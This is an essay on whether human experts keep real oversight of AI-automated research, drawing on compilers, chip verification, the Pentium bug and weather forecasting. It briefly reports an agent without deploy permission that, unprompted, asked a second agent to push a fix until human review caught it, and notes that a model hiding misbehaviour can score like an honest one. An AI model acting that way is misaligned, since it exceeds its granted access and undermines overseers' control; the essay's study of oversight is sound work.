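# Whether human experts keep real oversight when a field automates its own research

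## What it means for an expert to stay in the loop

Human oversight of automated research is the work people do to understand and control research that machines carry out for them. It has become a practical problem in artificial intelligence (AI) because AI researchers are automating their own jobs. At leading AI companies, AI agents now write most of the code, and people approve it. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a code editor to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human input between steps. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it was adding to its codebase in May 2026. Barrett (2026), in *AI is now building its own successor*, reported that leading laboratories made two disclosures in one September week, both showing that AI increasingly builds the next version of itself.

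People describe engineers who approve proposed changes as "in the loop", whether they read each change closely and send back the ones with mistakes or just click a button forty times a day. The question is whether experts in a field will still review work closely once machines do most of it.

### What AI researchers do

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training, which adjusts a very large set of numbers to improve the model's outputs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the research behind such models into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would make fewer arithmetic mistakes if its training data included worked solutions. She writes code that trains one model with the solutions and one without, starts both runs, watches for crashes and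 compares the scores. Then she has to judge whether the difference is real and whether it matters. AI R&D automation is the use of AI for any part of this work, from suggesting the idea to doing the whole job.

Alignment research follows the same steps, but it studies how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to check whether they do. One open problem is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a project it published in April 2026, Anthropic gave that problem to a group of AI agents. The agents designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and someone has to notice a problem like that before anyone relies on the result. Chan and colleagues suspect that safety research may be harder to speed up than other AI research because safety is harder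 to measure. For example, a model that hides its misbehaviour can get the same score as one that doesn't misbehave.

### Self-automating fields

A field is self-automating when its own members build or adopt the tools that take over their core work. AI research fits this definition, but telephone operation did not, because the operators did not design the automatic exchanges that replaced them.

When a field automates its own research, the people who supervise the machine have done the work by hand, and they usually have some say in how fast they give it up. This is an advantage over fields that outsiders automate. But the supervisors are also checking a tool that they chose, and they have often staked their reputations on its success.

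*Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) recounts a cautionary case from laboratory chemistry. In 2023 the team behind A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, announced that it had made 41 new inorganic compounds in under three weeks. Two chemists, Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, reanalysed the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. *Nature* eventually published a correction. The project's own experts had missed errors that other experts in the field could see. A field can keep its oversight even when a team has lost it, but only if outsiders can examine the team's work, and AI companies keep much of their internal research confidential.

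### Oversight and the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as both understanding the process and exercising informed control over it to get the desired outputs, for example by reviewing AI-written work for errors. Because the control must be informed, a manager who can cancel any experiment but does not know what the experiments are for does not have oversight.

Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. The size of the gap depends partly on oversight capacity, meaning the expertise, staff time and monitoring tools available for the job. But a company may have all of these and still skip the checking to save money or time. There is also no agreed unit for how much oversight a process needs, and people disagree about how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. Chan and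 colleagues therefore track changes in the need rather than its absolute level.

Automation can narrow or widen the gap. It can narrow the gap by taking over routine coding, which gives researchers more time for checking, though they may spend that time making models more capable and so create more to check. It can widen the gap by taking researchers away from hands-on work, so that they lose the detailed knowledge of the code they need to spot errors. Anthropic's account includes one example of this loss, an employee who described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

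Both effects can occur at once. If a laboratory doubles its hours of checking while its agents produce five times as many experiments, the gap has probably still grown. To measure this, Chan and colleagues propose going back over AI-produced work and counting the defects, grouped by how much oversight each piece received.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Some of the confusion around the phrase "human in the loop" arises because it comes from several fields. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to aviation, where the human was there to prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorised serious actions; and machine learning, where the human supplied feedback for training.

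*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a cleaner test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If the work stops, the person is in the loop and acts as a gate. If the work goes ahead but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is on the loop and acts as a switch. For example, a system that needs someone's approval before it acts has a gate, while one that gives someone thirty seconds to veto has a switch. The two may look alike on a screen, but only the second goes ahead if the person doesn't respond.

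A person on the loop may watch the system live, review its work afterwards and correct its future behaviour, or set limits on it beforehand. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is too slow to intervene, but somebody can still adjust the settings that trigger the brakes. A person who can do none of these things is out of the loop. Mitchell and colleagues also apply that phrase to people who still hold a formal position but have lost track of what the system is doing, which is much harder to see from outside.

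Real organisations mix these positions. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) describes a classifier that decides whether a proposed change needs approval from nobody, one person or two. A person must always approve changes to some parts of the code. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton adds that people later review a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards the riskier ones. People are therefore in the loop for changes that need their approval and on the loop for changes approved automatically.

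Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, also reports a case in which a human check worked. An agent that could diagnose faults but had no permission to deploy repairs asked a second agent, which could write code, to push the fix, though nobody had told it to do so. A human review step caught the attempt.

The steps that require human approval can change over time. When Anthropic introduced its automated reviewer, it wrote in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that approving a change was "still a human call". By November 2026, Kobie (2026) was reporting in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* on a service whose agents can approve changes themselves. People in other industries expect a similar shift. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, almost all participants described being in the loop as today's default,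 and many expected to move to being on the loop. One participant, speaking about the energy industry, hoped to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew.

Moving an expert from in the loop to on the loop does not automatically reduce oversight. Baum and Laux note that a person in the loop who clicks "approve" every time without judgment provides no oversight, while an attentive person on the loop may catch many problems. They also argue that an overseer, in that role, is always outside the decision chain, because anyone the process needs in order to run is part of what must be overseen. This seems too strict for research, where the person who examines an experiment before approving it is often the one best placed to find the flaw. Chan and colleagues' definition allows that reviewer to count as an overseer. Baum and Laux do accept that one person can be both a part of the process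 and its overseer, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks, and their worry about divided loyalties applies under either definition.

### What effective oversight requires

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. From that purpose they derive four conditions that the person must meet for oversight to work.

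- **Causal power.** The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that the organisation ignores by default.
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is not necessary.
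- **Self-control.** The person can choose a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can destroy this, and so can boredom: if watching a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the oversight fails however well-meaning the watcher.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk. A researcher whose promotion depends on a positive result has a reason not to look too hard.

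Sterz and colleagues treat the effectiveness of oversight as a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. The conditions for effective oversight can also interfere with each other. Holding people accountable for their decisions should keep them attentive, but if they have to file a report each time they overrule the machine, they may stop overruling it.

### Persisting, eroding and nominal oversight

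The four conditions describe what a person needs, but some of them, especially intentions, are hard to observe. An outside observer can assess the same thing by asking three questions.

One way to test whether an expert is still in the loop is to ask them to explain the work with the AI system switched off. The explanation only has to cover the part they are responsible for. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental picture of its codebase, and the same is surely true of many large programs written by hand.

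The direct way to test whether an expert would notice serious errors is to plant some and count how many the expert catches. Clinton's team already tests its AI reviewers this way, by trying to slip malicious changes past them, and the method would work on human reviewers too.

Would an objection change what happens? Here the evidence is what followed the last few times that somebody objected.

| Outcome | Explains the work unaided | Notices serious errors | Objection changes what happens |
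|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight persists | Yes | About as often as before automation | Yes |
| Oversight erodes | Less fully than before | Less often than before | Usually |
| Oversight becomes nominal | Often not | Hardly ever, or too late to matter | No, or no informed objection ever comes |

Oversight persists only if the expert passes all three tests. It is eroding if the expert does worse on them over time. It has become nominal if the expert still signs off on the work but fails the second or third test outright because they lack understanding, time or power. If an expert cannot explain the work but still catches its errors, perhaps with the help of automated checks, oversight is eroding.

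Wang's post describes "did a human read the code?" as an imprecise proxy for what could go wrong with a change and which check should catch it, which is an objection to tests of this kind. The Claude Code team instead tracks how often it has to undo changes and how often something breaks. The objection is fair as a point about reading, and none of the three questions depends on whether anyone read anything. But counts of breakages miss errors that don't break anything, such as a false research conclusion reached while every program involved runs perfectly.

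In a hypothetical case, a researcher asks an agent to find out whether a new training method makes a model give fewer false answers. Overnight, the agent trains one model with the old method and one with the new, tests each on 1,000 questions, and reports in one page that the rate of false answers fell from 20% to 10%. If she approves, her company will use the new method in a much larger training run.

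The report is wrong because the agent's scoring script discards any answer above a certain length, and the new method makes answers longer. The script discarded 300 of the new model's answers and none of the old model's. Of the 700 that remained, 70 were false, which gives the reported 10%. But 150 of the discarded answers were also false, so the true rate is 220 in 1,000, or 22%, slightly worse than before.

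If the researcher still has real oversight, she can explain how the script decides which answers are false, so she thinks to ask how many answers it scored. She finds the 300 missing answers and refuses to approve the large run, so it is delayed.

Suppose that a year later she receives ten such reports a day. She can still explain what the experiment was for, but she is vague about the scoring. Some days she notices an odd number and finds a mistake like this one, and other days she misses it. Her oversight has eroded, although her refusal still stops a run.

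Her oversight could become nominal in two ways. She might approve the report only because it reads well. Or she might understand the experiment perfectly, find the missing answers and object, but change nothing because the large run began an hour before the request reached her and nobody intends to stop it.

The company could also put her on the loop instead of in it, by starting the large run at midnight unless she intervenes. The three questions would stay the same, but inattention would be riskier, because the run would start even if she hadn't read the report. If the agent had made no mistake, she might well have approved the experiment in every one of these versions, so nobody could tell from the record of her approvals which version she was in. To find out, somebody would have to ask her to explain the scoring, or plant an error and see whether she caught it.

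## How programmers and chip designers automated their work and changed roles

Role shift happens when experts stop doing a task and start specifying it and checking the result, as when a researcher goes from running experiments herself to approving overnight experiments. A specification states what a piece of work is supposed to do, so that somebody can check the work against it.

The roles of programmers and chip designers changed decades ago, when they automated much of their work with tools developed in their own fields. They fared better than the people who did calculations by hand before them. Almost no programmer now reads the instructions that a processor executes, and almost no chip designer draws transistors, but both groups still largely understand and control what they make.

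### Human computers

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. David Alan Grier's *When Computers Were Human* is a history of the occupation. The occupation lasted about two centuries, according to *Before computers, there were these humans*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, and then quickly disappeared as electronic machines became faster and, eventually, more reliable.

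During the Second World War, the US Army employed human computers to calculate the paths of shells. It also paid for ENIAC, an electronic machine that would do the same calculations. Light (1999), in *When Computers Were Women*, writes that nearly two hundred young women did the work by hand and that six of them, or about 3%, went on to program the machine. Dudley Observatory's *What Happened to the Women Computers?* gives a base of 80 women, which would make the share 7.5%. It is also uncertain whether all six had been human computers, since the National Women's History Museum's *Women and Computing* describes only some of them that way. These counts cover only ENIAC's first programmers. Other women may have learned to program later, so the share of all human computers who became programmers is unknown.

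Planning was the skill that carried over to programming. *Women Were First Computer Programmers* (Women's eNews, 2012) reports that the senior women, who had college-level mathematics, wrote detailed "plans of computation" for their colleagues to carry out. Writing a program is much the same job, except that a machine carries out the plan. But the new job moved away from the people who had the skill. According to the Clayman Institute for Gender Research, managers first assumed that the real brainwork lay in the hardware, and employers began to train men as programmers once they saw how hard programming was.

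Two outsiders, John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert, proposed ENIAC, so human computers did not automate their own field. The programmers who followed them did automate their own work.

### How programmers automated programming

Early programmers wrote out every instruction the machine would execute. John Backus, who led the IBM team that created the programming language FORTRAN, described this as a "black art" in a 1978 talk. In *Transcript of Presentation*, he recalled that each programmer had "inscrutable tricks" for making programs fast and fitting them into tiny memories.

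Much of the work was also repetitive. Grace Hopper, a mathematician who had programmed one of the first large American calculating machines, wrote that anyone who had been coding for more than a month wanted to use pieces of one problem in another (Hopper, 1955). Her program A-0, which was running in 1952, met this need. The programmer listed routines by number, and A-0 copied them from a library and joined them into one program. Hopper called A-0 a compiler, but unlike later compilers it did not translate formulas, so the programmer still had to think in the machine's terms.

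Money was the main reason to go further. Backus (1981) reports in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that in the early 1950s the programmers at a computer centre usually cost at least as much as the computer, which spent a quarter to a half of its time on debugging. If programmers are half of the total cost and debugging takes up half of the machine's time, programming and debugging together make up three-quarters of the cost.

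Most programmers still doubted that a machine could write efficient programs, because the existing "automatic programming" systems slowed the computer down by a factor of five or ten and their promoters had oversold them. When Backus and two colleagues toured IBM's customers in late 1954 and early 1955 to describe FORTRAN, most listeners did not believe it would produce efficient programs. The team itself thought customers might well reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones. It therefore treated designing the language as the easy part and put most of its effort into making the compiled programs efficient. For over two years the team kept expecting to finish the compiler in about six months, and IBM finally distributed it in April 1957.

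The early tests of FORTRAN were informal. Backus et al. (1957), in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, describe a programmer who spent four hours writing a job as 47 FORTRAN statements, which the compiler turned into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days and would not have made the program appreciably faster. This was one programmer's estimate for one job, reported by the people who built the compiler, but customers found similar savings. Ryckman, in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*, reported that at General Motors' research laboratories FORTRAN cut the effort of coding by a factor of five to ten and the overall cost of a typical job by a factor of 2.5. By the autumn of 1958, FORTRAN was producing more than half of the instructions for about 60 computer centres.

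### What a compiler does

A compiler translates a program from a language that people can read into instructions that a processor can execute. Suppose an engineer wants to solve the equation Ax² + Bx + C = 0. In FORTRAN, she can get one of the two solutions with a single line, in which `*` means "multiply", `**` means "to the power of" and `SQRTF` takes a square root:

`ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A`

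The compiler then works in steps.

1. It splits the line into names, numbers and symbols and works out the order of the operations. If a bracket is missing, it stops and reports an error.
2. It turns each operation into simple instructions, such as "divide B by 2" and "multiply A by C".
3. It looks for savings. `B/2.0` appears twice, so FORTRAN's compiler calculated it only once. It also squared the result by multiplying it by itself, which is quicker than using the general routine for powers.
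4. It decides where the processor will keep each value. Processors have only a few very fast storage places, called registers. FORTRAN's compiler first wrote the program as if the machine had an unlimited number of the registers used for stepping through tables of data, and then rearranged it to fit the three that the machine really had.
5. It converts the instructions into the numeric codes that the machine executes and adds any library routines the program needs, such as the one for square roots.

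A compiler's output may look nothing like its input. Backus recalled that his team often thought the compiler had made a mistake, then studied the compiled program carefully and found that it was correct. Whoever had written the relevant part of the compiler could usually explain what had happened. Sheldon Best, who wrote the part that assigned registers, went back to MIT before it was fully debugged, and two colleagues had to study and diagram it before they could finish debugging it. So the team still understood the lower level, but very few people understood each part of it.

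### Why almost nobody reads the output

FORTRAN's first users read the code its compiler produced. Ryckman remembered it as "great sport" to scan the compiled program and wonder whether the compiler was brilliant or insane. Programmers today rarely read compiled code, except for specialists such as compiler writers, security researchers and people trying to make a program as fast as possible.

This trust is justified partly because a programming language has a fixed definition, which an English request to an AI agent lacks. FORTRAN's manual explained in 51 pages what each kind of statement meant, so a programmer could work out what a program should do without knowing which instructions the compiler would choose. The programmer with the 47 statements got a wrong answer the first time he ran his job. He studied the results, traced the mistake to one of his own statements, and corrected it without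 looking at the 1,000 instructions.

Compilers are also repeatable. The same compiler with the same settings should turn the same program into the same instructions every time, so a programmer who finds a fault can show it to someone else. This matters more when there are many users, because a fault reported by one can be fixed for all of them. After IBM released FORTRAN, team member Hal Stern received telegrams, letters and phone calls about bugs from all over the country. He passed each problem to whoever had written the faulty section, then sent the correction to every computer centre. Popular compilers have been corrected through user reports for decades.

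The remaining reason is that compiler developers test each change by rerunning large collections of programs with known results. In 2011 a group at the University of Utah showed that these collections had missed many bugs.

### Testing the compilers

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) presents Csmith, a tool that writes random but valid C programs. If two compilers translate the same program and the results behave differently, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years the group reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Silent errors are more serious because the programmer gets no warning that the finished program does something other than what she wrote.

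Many users and heavy testing are reasonable grounds for trusting a tool on ordinary programs, but weaker grounds on unusual ones. Csmith exposed these bugs with random programs that look very different from what people write. If ordinary programs had often triggered the bugs, somebody would probably have reported them already.

One compiler, CompCert, did much better. It comes with a computer-checked proof, like those mathematicians now use for theorems, that its main translation steps preserve the program's meaning. Yang and colleagues, quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), report that they used about six years of processor time to test the version of CompCert then under development and found no case in which it produced wrong code. They found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested, but none of that type in CompCert.

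The result has limits. As jifengwu2k (2022) points out in *Paper Reading*, Csmith could not generate programs that use strings, recursion or numbers with a decimal point, all of which are common in real software. CompCert also optimizes programs less than the leading compilers do, according to Regehr, one of Csmith's authors, so people who choose it for its proof get slower programs. Regehr also guesses that Csmith, at about 40,000 lines, has as many bugs per line as the average compiler. Such bugs are less worrying than they might be because a person can examine a reported failure before anyone acts on it.

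### How chip designers stopped drawing

In the 1970s, chip designers drew the shapes on each layer of material in a chip, with a transistor wherever certain shapes crossed. They also had to know how thin and how close together a particular factory could make those shapes. Carver Mead and Lynn Conway's textbook *Introduction to VLSI Systems* (1980) replaced much of this knowledge with a short set of rules, in which every distance was a multiple of one basic length. People who had never worked in a chip factory could now design chips, and the rules were simple enough for software to apply.

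In the late 1980s, chip companies began to adopt logic synthesis, which automated the next part of the job, choosing the logic gates (the small circuits that combine ones and zeros). The designer uses a language such as Verilog to describe what the circuit should do. For example, one line can state that the circuit adds two numbers and stores the sum on each tick of the clock. Synthesis software then turns the description into gates, and other programs position the gates and draw the wires between them.

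This resembles compiling, but chip designers usually add a step that most programmers skip. They run a separate program that checks mathematically whether the gates do what the description requires. This gives them evidence about the particular chip, so they don't have to rely only on the synthesis software's good record.

Chip designers are more careful than programmers because their mistakes cost more to fix. A programmer can correct an error and recompile in minutes, but a chip designer who finds one after manufacture may have to pay for a new version of the chip and wait months for it. Chip companies therefore put great effort into verification, checking before manufacture that the design does what it should, mostly by simulating it on a computer.

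### How checking came to dominate

Siemens, which sells software for designing and verifying chips, has surveyed the industry with the Wilson Research Group for almost twenty years. Siemens reported that verification took up 49% of the average project's time in 2007, and Semiconductor Engineering's *The Weather Report* gave a figure of 53% for 2018. The share rose only slightly while chips became far more complicated.

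The bigger change was a shift in staffing from design towards verification. Siemens' *Part 8* (2022) reports that between 2007 and 2022, demand grew by about 2.7% a year for design engineers and 6.2% for verification engineers. At those rates, demand after fifteen years was about 1.5 times its starting level for designers and about 2.5 times for verification engineers. By 2022 the average project had roughly one verification engineer for each designer, and some processor projects had five. Designers also spent 49% of their time on verification. If verification engineers did nothing else, verification took about three-quarters of the two groups' combined time on an average project.

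Automation has not been enough to get chips right the first time. In Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study*, Harry Foster, the company's chief scientist for verification, reports that only 5% of respondents working on chips achieved first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version was good enough to go into production. That was down from 14.4% in 2024. The study also found that most projects are behind schedule and that verification still takes roughly half of their time.

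These numbers need some care because the survey has an unusually large share of people who work on processors and AI chips, which are among the hardest to get right. In 2024 Siemens also changed how it recruits participants, so its *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) warns against comparing results from 2024 onward directly with earlier ones. The fall from 2024 to 2026 is more reliable, but Foster does not think the data support any single explanation. Inexperience may be one cause. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* found that the 2024 figure was especially low among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own.

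Chip designers probably have not lost control in the way that someone might fear from automation. Siemens lists faulty logic, firmware, security, power and timing among the causes of failed first versions, and does not mention synthesis software that chose the wrong gates. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that a chip can fail when its parts interact, even if each part passes its checks. The weak point is that people find it hard to specify and test everything that a complicated system should do. When a first version fails, the company usually finds out before it sells the chip, so the designers still catch their errors, but late and at great expense.

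Chip designers are now automating verification as well. In Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants reported using AI in verification beyond pilot projects, though only 9.0% had integrated it broadly. A lack of trust in the results was one of the main obstacles.

### The Pentium division bug

The most famous error to get past a chip company's checks was in Intel's Pentium processor. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, noticed that his calculations with prime numbers were slightly wrong and traced the error to how the chip divided numbers.

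The Pentium used a built-in table of values to speed up division, but some entries were missing. Intel said at the time that a script error had left out five of them. In *Intel's $475 million error*, Shirriff (2024) examined the chip itself and found that 16 entries were missing, five of which could cause wrong answers, and that the real cause was a mathematical mistake in the table's definition. This differs from a compiler bug because software that translates a wrong definition correctly will still produce a wrong circuit.

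Ordinary testing was unlikely to catch the error, because Intel estimated that only about one in nine billion random divisions would trigger it. Nobody can test every case, since there are more than 10³⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers. Intel called the bug "an extremely minor technical problem", and for most users that was true. But after weeks of bad publicity, the company agreed to replace everyone's faulty chips, at a cost of $475 million.

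Afterwards, Intel changed how it checked its designs. TechRadar's *Pentium FDIV* quotes a statement in which Intel describes its validation methods as dramatically improved, but the company had an interest in saying so. The blog post *the pentium fdiv bug and recall* gives better evidence. It reports that Intel and other manufacturers made more use of formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design meets its specification for every possible input. This helped Intel find several bugs in the later Pentium 4 that could have caused a similar scandal, and fix them before release.

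### When experts can stop looking

A programmer who never reads machine code can still have real oversight. She can explain her program without help, notice serious errors by running it, and refuse to release it. She no longer follows the translation into machine code, but she still understands the task. This works only because her program specifies what the machine should do. If it left important behavior unspecified, the compiler would determine that behavior, and she would have to read the compiler's output to find out what the machine would do.

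She also needs good grounds for trusting the translation. Programmers mostly rely on a tool's long public record, and chip designers on a separate check on each result. The separate check gives stronger grounds for trust, and it works even for a new tool with no record.

Neither helps if the specification is wrong, as Intel's table was. Such errors have to show up where people still look, and early enough to correct cheaply. Wrong answers on printouts usually did in the 1950s, but Intel's error did not, because it caused only one wrong division in nine billion, in chips that customers had already bought.

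A field also needs some people to keep the old skill, though perhaps very few. Without people who can read machine code, nobody could repair a compiler. People also examine the machine code when lives depend on the result. For the most safety-critical aircraft software, certification rules require developers to account for any machine code that they cannot trace directly to the program they wrote.

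Experts don't necessarily wait for these conditions before they change roles. In the *Transcript of Question and Answer Section*, Backus said that customers took up FORTRAN so quickly mainly for economic reasons. They adopted it while its developers were still mailing out corrections and its error messages were so cryptic that a missing bracket was reported as a "nonzero level reduction". Programmers therefore had good reason to use the compiler well before they could safely stop checking it.

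## What weather forecasters and chess players still add to better machines

Weather forecasters have corrected computer output every day since the late 1950s, and they find out within days whether their corrections helped. This makes forecasting a good field for measuring added value, meaning how much better the result is with the expert than with the machine alone.

If an expert's added value is large, removing the expert makes the result clearly worse. As it shrinks, an employer needs another reason to keep paying for the expert. If it is negative, the expert's corrections do more harm than good.

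### Measuring added value

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center study the output of many computer models and then issue an official forecast of each storm's position and wind speed. They do this every six hours, and after the season the center compares each forecast with what the storm did. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, define skill as the percentage by which a forecast improves on a simple baseline:

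skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

The baseline program knows how the storm has been moving and how past storms behaved, but nothing about the current state of the atmosphere. Added value is then a subtraction:

added value = skill of expert plus machine − skill of machine alone

For example, the 2025 comparison included 103 forecasts of an Atlantic storm's position three days ahead. On average, the baseline missed by 293.5 nautical miles and the official forecast by 81.4, so the official forecast had a skill of 100 × (293.5 − 81.4) ÷ 293.5, or 72.3%.

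| Forecast | Average error (nautical miles) | Skill | Forecasters' added value over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 81.4 | 72.3% | |
| Simple average of several models | 98.8 | 66.3% | +5.9 points |
| Weighted average that corrects for past errors | 87.4 | 70.2% | +2.0 points |
| Google DeepMind's AI model | 66.5 | 77.3% | −5.1 points |

So the same forecasters added or subtracted value in the same season, depending on which machine they are compared with. A different baseline would change the size of these figures but not their sign.

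The comparison with DeepMind is a little unfair to the forecasters. It was the model's first season, so they had no long record to justify following it, and picking the best model is easy once the season is over. The result also varied with lead time and ocean basin. At five days, the official Atlantic forecast had a slightly smaller error than DeepMind's, though there were only 59 forecasts to compare. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind had the smaller error from two days onward.

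### How forecasters correct a model

Meteorologists largely automated their own field. They built the first numerical models, which calculate future weather from the laws of physics, although many experienced forecasters said such models would never produce a decent forecast. Snellman (1977) recalls this prediction in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* and notes that the national centre's forecasts improved dramatically after 1958, when model output began to arrive in time for forecasters to use. In the 1970s the National Weather Service added Model Output Statistics (MOS), which uses past relationships between model output and local weather to predict, for example, the chance of rain in a particular city.

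*Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) describes how forecasters at that centre, which covers the whole United States, used model forecasts in 2012. For rain in the next 6 to 12 hours, they relied mainly on observations. Beyond 36 hours, they almost always blended several models, judging for themselves which to trust. They then drew lines of equal rainfall on a map, and software turned the lines into numbers. For temperatures three to seven days ahead, they weighted each model and edited the result at any of 448 places where they thought it was wrong. They could leave out a model if it had produced a tropical cyclone they didn't believe in.

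Software already handled part of the correction. For each place, a program kept a running average of a model's past errors and updated it like this:

new bias = 0.98 × old bias + 0.02 × latest error

Suppose a weather model has been running 3 degrees too warm in some valley, and its latest forecast was 5 degrees too warm. A correction program updates its estimate of the bias to 3.04 degrees and subtracts that from the next forecast. A forecaster who has learned over many years that the model runs warm there can no longer improve the forecast with that knowledge. She can still improve it when the weather is unusual, because the program has too few similar cases to learn from.

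### "Meteorological cancer"

Experts can also add less value because they stop trying. Snellman, who ran scientific services for the National Weather Service's western region, complained that a forecaster could come to work, accept the computer's guidance, put it into words and go home without using any knowledge of meteorology. He called this "meteorological cancer" because it was spreading slowly. He partly blamed incentives, since forecasters who departed from the guidance usually got criticism when they were wrong but seldom got praise when they were right.

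He knew his evidence that forecasts were getting worse was weak. Forecasts for Chicago had declined slightly over six years, which might have been a symptom. But he joked that one could just as well credit an earlier improvement there to his own departure from the office.

In December 1975 Snellman's region tried to reverse the decline by scoring each office on how much its rain forecasts improved on MOS and sending every office the weekly rankings. The forecasters' lead over MOS had been shrinking, but that winter it grew, and they produced the best rain probabilities the region had ever issued. This was a single winter with no comparison group, and Snellman was promoting the programme. Still, forecasters who had lost their skill were unlikely to regain it in a few months, so the earlier decline was probably due to reduced effort. Snellman also worried about loss of skill, and compared forecasters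 who step in only for critical situations to athletes who never practise.

The region also found that the official scoring system could miss an important difference between forecasters and MOS. Between March and September 1976, forecasters correctly predicted 28% of the occasions when cloud at an airport was below 1,000 feet, compared with 11% for MOS, yet the National Weather Service's method gave the two about equal scores. These percentages leave out false alarms, but they concern the conditions pilots most need to know about.

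### The long record against the models

Novak and colleagues compared the Weather Prediction Center's forecasts with those of several models. For rain, they used the threat score, the number of correct forecasts of an event divided by the number of times it was forecast, happened, or both. Over two decades, the forecasters' score for an inch or more of rain in a day was 20% to 40% higher than the scores of two American models.

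The forecasters kept this lead while the models improved. The score of one of the two models, the Global Forecast System, rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012. An earlier analysis had estimated that this model would need 14 years to reach the level the forecasters had achieved in 2001. Novak and colleagues repeated the analysis for 2012 and estimated about 13 years. The forecasters also used the improved models, so their own forecasts got better as the models did.

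However, the forecasters' lead disappeared when Novak and colleagues compared them with a stronger program that combined many models and corrected their known biases. In 2012 its rain forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the human ones, even for extreme rain of three inches a day, and its forecast for the next day was ready about an hour earlier. For maximum temperatures five to seven days ahead, a bias-corrected set of European forecasts was significantly more accurate than the forecasters. These tests covered only two years and two kinds of forecast, but they are a better guide to the future than the tests against raw models, because a weather service that dismissed its forecasters would use the best automatic forecast it had.

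### Rare and severe weather

The evidence that forecasters add value is strongest in unusual weather. Novak and colleagues found that forecasters' small changes to MOS temperatures made them about 5% more accurate, while rare changes of 8°F or more improved them by about 15%. So the forecasters were fairly good at recognising when MOS was badly wrong, although it was easier to improve on than the bias-corrected models.

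More recent evidence comes from forecasts of rapid intensification, which the National Hurricane Center defines as an increase of at least 30 knots (about 35 miles per hour) in a storm's maximum winds within 24 hours. It can turn a moderate storm into a severe one overnight. Cangialosi and colleagues report that between 2023 and 2025 the official forecasts detected more of these episodes than the models they were compared with, and also did better when false alarms were counted. This held in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. But the center first used AI models in its daily work in 2025, so most of the comparison predates their use.

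Forecasters can also do well when the models disagree. The models diverged widely on the path of Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025. According to NOAA, the hurricane center's parent agency, the official forecast four days before landfall was only 11 nautical miles off, and official forecasts outperformed nearly every model over the whole storm. DeepMind's model did as well or slightly better.

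An average over all forecasts can hide this sort of contribution. Suppose a forecaster accepts the machine's storm track 90 times out of 100 and changes it 10 times. Seven of the changes reduce the error by 50 miles and three increase it by 50 miles. The net gain is 200 miles, or 2 miles per forecast, which looks negligible. But if the ten storms were all approaching cities, her changes might have been well worth her salary. It therefore makes sense to measure added value separately for severe cases, though these are so rare that a clear answer can take years.

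### Forecasting with AI models

AI weather models learn from past records how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, rather than calculating the weather from physical equations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its AI model, AIFS, into daily operation alongside its physics-based model on 25 February 2025. It reported improvements of up to 20% on many measures and about a thousandfold reduction in energy per forecast (ECMWF, 2025). In July 2025 it added a version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes. Such models have not made the older science unnecessary, because they still mostly depend on data that ECMWF prepares with its physics-based system (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025).

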